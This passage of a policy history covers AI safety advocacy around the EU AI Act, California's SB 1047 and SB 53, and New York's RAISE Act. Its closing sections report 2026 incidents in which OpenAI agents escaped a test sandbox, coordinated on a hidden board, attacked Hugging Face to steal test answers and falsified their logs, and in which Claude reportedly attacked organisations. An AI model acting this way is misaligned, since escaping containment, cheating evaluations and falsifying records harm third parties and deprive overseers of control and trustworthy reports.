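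The letter faulted RAND's preliminary report on biological attacks, which was a weak example for the critics' case. According to the abstract in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, the report said only that AI could produce worrying text and that its practical effect needed more research. RAND was also already running the kind of controlled study the field lacked.

Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat and one of the six, later opposed California's SB 1047, partly because she saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. The federal agency that reviewed open weights in July 2024 also found too little evidence to justify limits. Better studies in 2023 would not have changed either judgment, since the first two controlled trials found no significant effect. The advocates' main problem was that the evidence for their forecast did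 not yet exist. By presenting the classroom exercise as that evidence, they made themselves easy for sceptics to criticise and gave some open-model developers a reason to doubt their later claims. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that a number of AI researchers had shared 1a3orn's post.

Governments kept worrying about biological weapons even as they turned against "safety". In May 2025 the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House China Committee (2025) asked the Commerce Department to give the AI Safety Institute a larger role in national security. Two months later the Trump administration published an AI plan that rejected much of Biden's approach but kept a section on biosecurity, with instructions to test frontier models for biological risks.

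## The late addition of foundation models to the EU AI Act

The European Commission's draft AI Act, published in April 2021, did not mention large general-purpose models, but the text that negotiators agreed in December 2023 had a chapter on them. Critics say that safety groups forced this chapter in too late, into a law designed for something else. They also say that it turned European companies and governments against the Act, and that the EU postponed much of the Act as a result.

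### A law about uses

The Commission's draft sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. High-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants or assessing borrowers, were legal if the provider met requirements on data, accuracy, documentation and human oversight, and checked the system against them before selling it. Chatbots and deepfakes needed little more than a label, and most other uses had no new rules.

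The scheme depended on each provider declaring an intended purpose for its system. A large language model can draft a poem or reject a job applicant without its maker having intended either use. Suppose a French company sold software for ranking applicants and had built it on GPT-3. The company would have had to document the training data and test for bias, even though OpenAI held the data, knew more about the model and could change it. OpenAI would have had no duties because it had declared no high-risk purpose.

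The April 2021 draft of the Act left out foundation models, which was understandable, since few people outside the field had heard of them. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compared the later attempts to include them to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

### From an exemption to a set of duties

National governments negotiate EU laws in the Council, under a presidency that rotates every six months. Slovenia held the presidency in late 2021 and proposed the first text on general-purpose AI systems, Article 52a, which mostly exempted such systems from the Act. Selling one would not by itself bring the seller under the Act, and whoever gave it a high-risk purpose would take on all the duties.

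Advocates disagreed about whether the Act should exempt general purpose AI systems. In *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a discussion on the EA Forum, one reader warned that an exemption would let companies avoid assessment of the systems that most needed it. Another preferred no regulation to the wrong kind, and thought an exemption would leave room for a better law later.

France took over the presidency in 2022 and did the opposite, proposing to regulate what Politico called the "brain" of AI systems. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022. Its new Article 4b applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses, and left the Commission to decide how. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) criticised this for postponing the hard questions. A provider could also avoid the requirements by ruling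 out every high-risk use in its instructions.

OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, too late to shape the Council's text. Governments had therefore accepted that general-purpose AI belonged in the Act before most voters had heard of the technology, and before the pause letter and the statement on extinction were published.

ChatGPT did affect Parliament's position, which was not yet settled. In February 2023 its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, suggested treating any system that wrote complex text without supervision as high risk, but they later dropped the idea. According to the law firm CMS, the term "foundation models" first appeared in the draft of 14 June 2023, the day Parliament voted. Article 28b of that draft required developers to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, to test their models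 and to register them. Makers of generative models would also have to summarise the copyrighted material they had trained on. These duties applied to foundation models of any size, even if nobody had built them into a product.

### Who wanted the change

Of the safety groups, the Future of Life Institute has the best claim to have started the push for rules on foundation models. It commented on the draft Act in August 2021, and Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk* dates the first calls for such rules to that month. According to a set of reading notes, its submission gave the example of GPT-3, which often linked Muslims with shootings and bombs. Its argument then had little to do with extinction. In May 2022 the institute argued that general-purpose software spreads to new fields faster than the EU can legislate. Open Future's *Future of Life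 Institute’s paper on GPAI* (2022) quotes the institute's call for the makers of such systems to share responsibility for safety, so that it did not fall "just on EU companies".

When France adopted the idea, *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) announced it under the headline "France backs major FLI position". Outsiders also thought the institute was effective. A Politico article, as summarised by NEWS.am, found that the institute had influenced some of the most controversial parts of the Act, with Google and Microsoft on the losing side.

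It was not alone, though. In October 2022 ten organisations sent a joint letter asking for duties on the developers of general-purpose systems. The signatories included The Future Society, another safety group, but also European Digital Rights, Access Now and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (Future of Life Institute, 2022). Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) reports that they wanted developers and deployers to share the duties according to their control and resources.

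AI ethics researchers pushed for the same thing the next spring, weeks after attacking the pause letter. In the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute calls for the Act to treat general-purpose models as "high risk", which was more than the Council had proposed. Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, cites Gebru to support regulating both risky applications and the models behind them.

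The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, had a more practical reason for wanting obligations on the makers of large models. Its members built products on models they couldn't inspect, and if the law left the makers out, those members would be responsible for faults they couldn't see or fix.

Members of Parliament also had their own reasons to act. In April 2023, twelve of those working on the Act published a reply to the pause letter. They found parts of it alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention, and promised rules for it. The letter may have strengthened their resolve, but they had already been working on the question for months. Parliament would very probably have written something about the models behind ChatGPT even if the institute had never opened an office in Brussels. The institute's influence is easier to see in 2021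 and 2022, when hardly anyone else was interested.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the December deal

Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) documented that the American companies had lobbied against these rules from the start. OpenAI had asked officials not to class its systems as high risk. European companies were harder for governments to ignore. Two weeks after Parliament's vote, 150 of them signed a letter saying the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* names three of the letter's initiators: the chair of Airbus, a venture investor, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister. O was by then advising Mistral, a Paris company founded that spring to build large language models, and owned shares in it. The investor's fund had also backed Mistral.

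Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the Act should return to its original design and regulate products rather than models. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, made a similar argument to the German government. Both companies stood to benefit, since fixed requirements are harder for a young company with few lawyers to meet than for Google. Jeremy Howard later made a similar case for regulating systems. Both approaches offered little protection against terrorists or hostile governments.

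In early October the Commission had suggested a compromise with two tiers, which Open Future's *AI Act and Open Source* describes as basic good practice for foundation models in general and further obligations for the most important ones. France, Germany and Italy rejected that approach in a joint paper in November. They wanted developers to publish information about their models under codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Table.Media's *AI Act dispute over foundation models and GPAI before the trilogue* reported that France called this "regulated self-regulation". Three of the EU's largest governments now opposed a chapter that Parliament insisted on, and the last round of talks was due on 6 December.

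Spain, which held the Council presidency, drafted a compromise. Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) contains the draft of 28 November, which Spain recommended to the other governments as having "only very limited obligations". The draft presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities above 10²⁶ FLOP, and that it had a large effect on the market once 10,000 European businesses had registered to use it. Developers could meet their duties by following a code of practice. The draft did not yet satisfy France, Germany and Italy, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*.

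The negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December, after three days of talks. It kept Spain's structure but lowered the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, which at the time probably covered GPT-4 and Google's Gemini but no European model. The number of business users remained only in an annex, as one factor the Commission may consider.

Under the final Act, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must:

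- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give the companies that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

Open-source developers are exempt from the first two obligations unless their model poses systemic risk. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose such risk, but its developer can present evidence that it doesn't. The Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft and attack, and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave.

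Mistral had won a lot, since its existing models fell below the threshold and most of their weights were public. In February 2024, before Parliament's final vote, the company announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested €15 million. Several members of Parliament who had heard for months about European sovereignty felt that Mistral had misled them.

### What the later critics complained about

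Critics of the chapter have to connect it to the EU's decision to loosen the Act in 2025, because bad feeling in 2023 is not enough to support their charge. There is some evidence of such a connection.

The most influential document of the EU's simplification drive was the report on European competitiveness that Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, wrote for the Commission in September 2024. Most of it is about investment, energy and fragmented markets, but it also criticises EU laws that restrict companies before any harm has occurred. One of its examples is the part of the AI Act that negotiators added last, the extra duties for models above a compute threshold. The report says some leading models had already passed that threshold.

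In a July 2025 letter, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. They wanted the delay to cover both the duties on general-purpose models due that August and the high-risk rules due a year later. The Commission refused within days.

On 10 July 2025 the Commission published the code of practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts had drafted. Bengio chaired one of the working groups. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Meta refused to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, as did Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two companies that had fought hardest against binding rules. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule,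 three weeks after the code was published.

Companies may have accepted the code because they had helped to soften it. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called an early draft "regulatory overreach", and concludes that technology companies succeeded in weakening the text. If so, the lobbying that the chapter provoked ended in a compromise that most of the industry could accept.

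In a September 2025 speech, a year after his report, Draghi said the code had clarified developers' responsibilities, but he asked the EU to pause the next stage, the rules for high-risk systems.

### What the omnibus postponed

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus" on AI, a single law making many small changes to the Act, mainly to delay the high-risk rules (European Commission, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). In April 2026 the Council still had five open points with Parliament, according to a negotiating paper (Council of the EU, 2026). They included new bans, the definition of a safety component, the marking of AI-generated content and the powers of the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. The duties on general-purpose models were not among them. The treatment of products under existing safety law held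 up the deal that month, Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reported.

Parliament approved the result on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for most high-risk rules. The table shows the changes in European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and when each part first entered the Act.

| Part of the Act | Entered the text | Change in 2026 |
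|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit (Article 6(2) and Annex III) | 2021 draft | Postponed by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Article 6(1) and Annex I) | 2021 draft | Postponed by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, with a narrower definition of "safety component" |
| AI in machinery (Annex I) | 2021 draft | Moved to the EU's separate law on machinery |
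| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | 2021 draft | Two bans added, on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| AI literacy of staff (Article 4) | Parliament, 2023 | Companies must support it but no longer ensure a sufficient level |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content (Article 50(2)) | Late 2023 | Four extra months for systems already on the market |
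| Duties on general-purpose models and the 10²⁵ presumption (Articles 51 to 55) | 2023 | None |
| Codes of practice for those models (Article 56) | 2023 | The Commission assesses a code publicly but can no longer approve it by a formal legal act |
| Supervision by the AI Office (Article 75) | 2023 | Extended to more systems that companies build on their own models |

The long delays all concern the original design. The omnibus even slightly increased one obligation on model makers. Article 25 already required suppliers of components for a high-risk system to agree in writing to help the system's provider comply, and it now lists AI models among those components.

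The stated reason for the delay also has little to do with foundation models. Companies need technical standards to know how to comply with the high-risk rules, and Europe's standards bodies had not written them. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. European Parliament Research notes that the bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended one that August, and had published only one standard by October 2026. The model chapter doesn't rely on those standards, because developers can use the code.

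The chapter could have damaged opinion of the whole Act and still have escaped the omnibus's cuts. It had already been in force for three months when the Commission proposed the omnibus, and legislators find it easier to delay a duty nobody has started to meet than to suspend one that companies are meeting. It also burdens few developers, whereas the high-risk rules cover employers, banks, hospitals and manufacturers in every member state.

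But the omnibus was one part of a much wider drive to simplify EU law. The Commission had begun with sustainability reporting, and in November 2025 it also proposed changes to the rules on privacy and data. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, blame lobbying by large technology companies for this, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The drive also covered carbon accounting and cookie banners, so it did not depend on the AI Act's chapter on foundation models. Critics who thought the omnibus too timid also objected to other parts of the Act. The law professor Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objected to excessive demands on high-risk systems and said that the EU had only delayed the problem.

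The charge is therefore mostly wrong. The addition angered France and Germany in 2023 and gave Draghi an example in 2024, but the EU postponed rules that the Commission had drafted before anybody lobbied it about general-purpose AI. There is a better case that the advocates rescued part of the Act. Without the addition, the Act would have entered 2026 with its main provisions delayed and no rules for the companies that build the most capable models.

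### The first enforcement test

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Incidents at two companies had already given the Commission occasion to use these powers. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the AI Office asked both companies for information. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described this as the first test of the rules. On 4 December Bloomberg reported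 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would say only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and both companies were testing when their models escaped. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

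The wording partly supports each side. Spain's draft of November 2023 required developers to assess systemic risks from placing a model on the market, putting it into service or using it. Article 55 of the final Act also covers risks from a model's "development", a word that negotiators added after that draft. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the safety chapter of the code, which calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life, including before release. However, the companies can cite the exemption for research, and no court has yet ruled on which provision prevails.

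## California's SB 1047

In California, the advocates started with a bill of their own, whereas the EU's duties on the largest models were added to a bill already under way. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, both houses passed it in August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. Critics say the bill tried to do too much at once, and that its first draft frightened people who might have accepted a milder one.

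Three groups sponsored SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm brought technical expertise, and Encode Justice, a youth organisation since renamed Encode, brought volunteers. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, mainly wanted a public computing cluster for researchers, and a provision for one became part of the bill.

### From the first text to the last

The bill's purpose hardly changed. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered damage on that scale from an AI system doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Both versions were also meant to count only marginal risk. The first covered harms that would be much harder to cause without the model, and the last excluded harm from information that an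 ordinary person could find elsewhere.

Legislators amended nearly everything else in ten rounds. The table compares the bill as Wiener introduced it (State of California, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, 2024) with the version that passed (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024).

| Provision | February 2024 | August 2024 |
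|---|---|---|
| Covered models | More than 10²⁶ operations in training, or similar performance or general capability | More than 10²⁶ operations and above the cost floor; a state agency resets the compute figure from 2027 |
| Cost floor | None | $100 million of computing at market prices |
| Fine-tuned models | The original developer answers for them, however much others change them | Whoever spends more than $10 million and at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations on fine-tuning becomes the developer |
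| Shutdown | All copies and derivatives in the possession "of a person" | Only training runs and copies that the developer controls |
| Liability | Up to 10% of development cost excluding labour, then 30%; a court can order the model's deletion | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, if a violation causes harm or imminent danger; damages as well |
| Perjury | Applies to a certificate that a model is safe | Gone; a senior officer signs a yearly statement |
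| Audits | The company's own, with outsiders "as appropriate" | Independent audit every year from 2026 |
| New state body | Frontier Model Division, which can issue guidance and charge fees | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which approves an agency's rules and guidance |
| Customer checks at data centres | Identity, payment and purpose of anyone renting enough compute to train a covered model | Much the same, with fines for data centres that break the rules |

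The perjury clause did the most damage to the bill's reputation. Under the February text, a developer could escape most of the duties by making a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. It could do this before training began, but then had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. Although perjury normally requires a knowing lie, and a cautious developer could follow the safety rules instead of certifying, it was strange to ask an engineer for this certification before the model existed.

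The final text dropped the determination and required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, point out that developers already owe this sort of care under ordinary negligence law. The bill would mainly have spelled out what that duty required and let the state act before anyone was hurt.

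The first definition of a covered model was also much broader than it looked, because it included any model that could be expected to match the benchmark scores of one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. As training methods improved, much smaller and cheaper training runs would have produced models that met it, a problem the cost floor removed.

Most amendments weakened the bill, but the audits became stricter and the data-centre checks hardly changed. Those checks applied to clusters with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, which at that speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

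### What two companies would have owed

Suppose a company releases an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest Llama 3.1, but trains it on 50 trillion tokens. That takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to make it a covered model if the computing cost more than $100 million. A start-up downloads it and fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of medical text:

6 × 405 billion × 1 billion ≈ 2.4 × 10²¹ operations

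At $100 million for 10²⁶ operations, the start-up's fine-tuning costs about $2,400. It would have to do roughly 12,000 times as much to reach the compute threshold, so it has no duties under the August text. It would have had none under the February text either, because those duties fell on developers of original models. But the February text required the original developer to set "reasonable requirements" for people who built on its model, so the start-up's licence might have included new conditions.

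The August version of the bill was loosely drafted on this point. A fine-tuned copy counted as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so on a literal reading the bill didn't cover the start-up's model. The original developer would still have had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications.

Now take a company that spends $150 million on computing to train a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, and releases it in 2026. Under the August text it would have to:

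1. before training, protect the model against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol, with trade secrets removed;
2. before release, test whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, keep the results and add suitable safeguards;
3. hold the model back if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained;
4. within 30 days of release, send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or somebody more senior;
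5. every year, hire an independent auditor, publish a version of the report and review its own procedures;
6. report any safety incident within 72 hours.

If the developer broke these rules and somebody was hurt as a result, the penalty could reach $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one, plus damages. Failing to publish the protocol would not by itself have led to that penalty, though the attorney general could have asked a court to order publication. If $60 million of the $150 million had gone to salaries, the computing would have cost only $90 million and the bill would not have applied.

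For a company covered by SB 1047, the decision whether to publish a model's weights mattered more than the bill's paperwork requirements. A company that published the weights would not have had to shut down other people's copies, but it would still have had to take reasonable care that modified copies did not enable a critical harm. No one knew how a court would apply that standard to an open model.

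### The campaigns for and against

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Organised opposition grew over the summer. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, with two Republicans voting for it and seven Democrats against. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists the votes by name. The Senate approved the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9 the next day.

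OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Musk, who runs xAI, supported it. Anthropic at first withheld its support, then gave cautious support after legislators accepted some of its suggestions. In a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told lawmakers that the bill would endanger the open models that start-ups depend on and would "rely on standards that do not exist".

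The best-known academic opponent was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, who wrote in *Fortune* that the bill's "kill switch" would in effect destroy open-source AI. She had also founded a start-up worth more than a billion dollars with backing from Andreessen's firm, which was running the loudest campaign against the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited Li when she came out against the bill. Mission Local reported that eight Californian members of Congress, including Lofgren and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom to veto the bill and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical".

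Opponents also sent Newsom an *Open Letter* with 228 signatures, a few of them duplicates. LeCun signed, as did professors at Berkeley and Stanford and many start-up founders. One founder said his company had begun moving its offices out of California.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, supported the bill, and Encode Justice recruited more than a hundred of the union's members. The union's own letter was mostly about voice copying and job losses, neither of which the bill addressed. Scott Alexander gave the supporters' account on Astral Codex Ten, drawing on anonymous sources in the campaign. He reported that Californians favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25 in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on. Opponents had earlier published a poll with a heavily slanted question.

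The advocates made one avoidable mistake in the campaign. Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, held equity in a company that sold AI safety services while his group sponsored a bill that required safety audits. He gave up the shares, worth about $20 million by Alexander's account, only after opponents attacked him for the conflict of interest.

### Which objections were true

Many of the complaints that reached Newsom in September were about clauses that legislators had already removed or rewritten.

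| Objection | February text | August text |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers could face perjury charges | True of developers who certified a model as safe | False |
| It would cover small developers | True in time, as training became cheaper | False, given the cost floor |
| Open developers would have to switch off copies they no longer hold | Possible; the wording was unclear | False |
| Publishing the weights of the largest models would become legally risky | True | Partly true |
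| It relied on standards that did not exist | True | True |
| It regulated models rather than their uses | True | True |
| The big AI companies wanted it to shut out competitors | False | False |

A few loose words in the bill did a lot of damage by inviting the kill-switch objection. The February text defined a full shutdown as stopping every copy in the possession "of a person", without saying which person. A worried reader could take that to mean anyone who had downloaded the model. The August text limited the definition to copies "controlled by a developer", so Li's warning was wrong about the bill that reached Newsom.

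Sherman's complaint about standards had more merit. The annual audits were due to begin in January 2026, but the state had until January 2027 to write the binding rules for them. For up to a year, auditors would have had to follow "best practices" in a profession that barely existed. Delaying the first audit by a year would have solved this.

Several signatories called the bill an attempt at regulatory capture, but OpenAI, Google and Meta, which were among the few companies it would have covered, were all trying to stop it. The objection that the bill regulated models rather than uses was accurate, but like Howard's case for regulating systems, it did not adequately address misuse by terrorists.

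Critics who objected in March were therefore often right, and the amendments show that Wiener listened. But his original bill had given opponents their best arguments, and people kept repeating them after he had removed the provisions that prompted them. The sponsors could have foreseen some of this, because the Center for AI Policy had a similar dispute with open-model developers six months before SB 1047 appeared.

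### The governor's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The bill's 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him. Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised ones became just as dangerous. It ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting or for important decisions. He also argued that regulation should rest on "empirical evidence and science". He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe and thought the state might have to act alone if Congress did not.

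Few supporters believed the first reason. Zvi Mowshowitz noted on his blog, thezvi, that Newsom had warned only weeks earlier of the bill's "chilling effect" on the industry, and argued that Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a bill that covered small models too. In 2025 Newsom signed a law that also targeted the largest developers, which supports their doubts.

Alexander suspected that donors had decided the matter. He named Ron Conway, an investor who had helped Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and apparently lobbied against the bill. This is plausible, but Alexander's evidence was only circumstantial. Newsom's objection about uses may also have been sincere. Governors hear from many more people about biased hiring software than about pandemics, and Newsom signed 17 other AI bills that session.

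### Three sets of lessons

Dean Ball, who had opposed the bill, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that it was "biting off more than it could chew". In his view, liability was the only major provision that the public had properly debated, although the bill would also have created an auditing industry, a regulator, customer checks and a state computing project. He advised its advocates to split it up and seek agreement separately on audits, whistleblower protection or transparency. He also warned them not to join unions and campaigners against disinformation in a general fight against technology, which he thought would turn AI safety into "just another generic left-wing cause".

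Kohler and Klaus, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, were more sympathetic. They thought the perjury clause and unfamiliar legal language had made the bill a target for criticism, but they wanted future bills to keep its "trust but verify" approach, in which companies choose their own methods and outsiders check the results. They singled out the audits as worth keeping. They also urged opponents to say how likely and how severe they think the harms are, and supporters to say how much they would restrict AI development to prevent them.

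Supporters put less blame on the bill's wording. Alexander thought they had lost because their opponents had spent decades building political influence, while the supporters had barely begun. He also thought the fight had won them new friends. In his view, left-wing magazines that might once have dismissed the advocates as stooges of the technology companies covered the bill fairly because the advocates had publicly stood up to those companies. Some supporters warned the industry that the next bill would be harsher.

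Ball's advice is the easiest to check, because the next bill was narrower and it passed. But a narrow bill might still have failed in 2024. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts, including Li, to advise him on AI rules, and the next bill built on the group's report. Without the fight over SB 1047, the group and its report might not have existed. OpenAI also opposed the narrower bill, so dropping the audits and the shutdown rule did not win over everyone.

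### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, into a transparency law for the largest AI companies. According to his announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the new provisions drew on the recommendations of the governor's group. Newsom signed the bill that September.

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June. That version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after securing changes that brought most of it into line with California's law. The table shows the amended act.

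| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Independent audits | Every year | None | None |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
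| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

For the company with the $150 million model, the highest fine for a first violation would drop from $15 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) said that California had given up safety and liability provisions after the industry lobbied against them. The remaining provisions mostly required openness. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report (Ziosi et al., 2026), argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. The law faced its first serious test in the summer of 2026.

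### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when they found a software flaw and used it to reach the internet. The agents left one another messages on a hidden board. About 1,200 agents found the board, and some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers to try to steal the answers to the test. The agents also falsified parts of their activity logs. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack and let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company had responded.

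At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law covers a short list of incidents, most of which involve death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in an evaluation designed to provoke it. Snow's conclusion is debatable, because the agents had falsified their logs and OpenAI was testing their hacking rather than their honesty, but OpenAI had no clear duty to tell the state about the attack.

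Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Its wording mostly supports him.

1. The models had to be covered. OpenAI does not publish its training costs, but a leading model of 2026 very probably took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing.
2. The attack had to be a kind of event on the bill's list. Two kinds fit. The agents acted "other than at the request of a user", since nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and the controls meant to contain them had failed.
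3. Testing was no excuse. Some of the bill's duties applied only once a company used a model for something other than training or evaluation, but the duty to report incidents had no such limit.
4. The event had to be one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm".

It is unclear whether the attack met the fourth condition, because stealing test answers is far less serious than causing mass casualties or $500 million of damage. OpenAI could have argued that the attack had revealed a danger without increasing it. The attorney general could have answered that hundreds of agents attacking a real company, outside anyone's control, plainly made a disaster more likely while the attack lasted. The attorney general's argument seems stronger, but a court might have had to decide. Wiener's February text did not contain this condition. It listed "a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior"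 that no user had requested, which describes the attack almost exactly. The amendments removed several bad clauses, but they also weakened one that would have been useful in 2026.

SB 1047 might not have prevented the attack. It would have required OpenAI to protect its models and to be able to shut them down, but the company could have formally met both requirements and still missed the flaw. Its first independent audit might not have been finished by June 2026. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored the bill, was more hopeful. He told Mission Local that the state could have begun setting up mandatory audits, and that companies would have had to take extra measures to prevent such incidents. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have brought state policy forward by about two years. The most likely gains were faster reporting and a broader audit. OpenAI would have had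 72 hours to report after it had good reason to believe that an incident had occurred, and it could not have told an auditor appointed under the law to exclude the company's own conduct.

OpenAI has since changed its position. In August 2026 it asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It had opposed that law too (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Newsom's office did not concede that the veto was a mistake. A spokesperson replied that Newsom had signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

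"It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," Wiener said in September, while running for Pelosi's seat in Congress with large donations from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. He was right that AI agents would soon escape their developers' control and attack other companies, which many opponents had called science fiction. The mass casualties the bill was written to prevent have not happened.

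Most of the eight members of Congress who had asked for the veto declined to comment or did not reply. Lofgren and Khanna said they did not regret asking. Khanna still thought regulation belonged at the federal level, and wanted a national institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the training method he blamed for the attack. The attack was not evidence against his argument for federal regulation, but two years after the veto Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law.

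## The loss of conservative support in the United States

In September 2023 the toughest plan for regulating AI in the US Senate had a Republican co-author. By the end of 2025 a Republican president was trying to override the state laws that AI safety advocates had won, and one of his closest advisers was calling the advocates part of a billionaires' plot. Conservatives had several quarrels with AI safety, and the advocates had caused only some of them, so critics are only partly right that the advocates let their cause become a Democratic one.

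### Republicans who wanted licences

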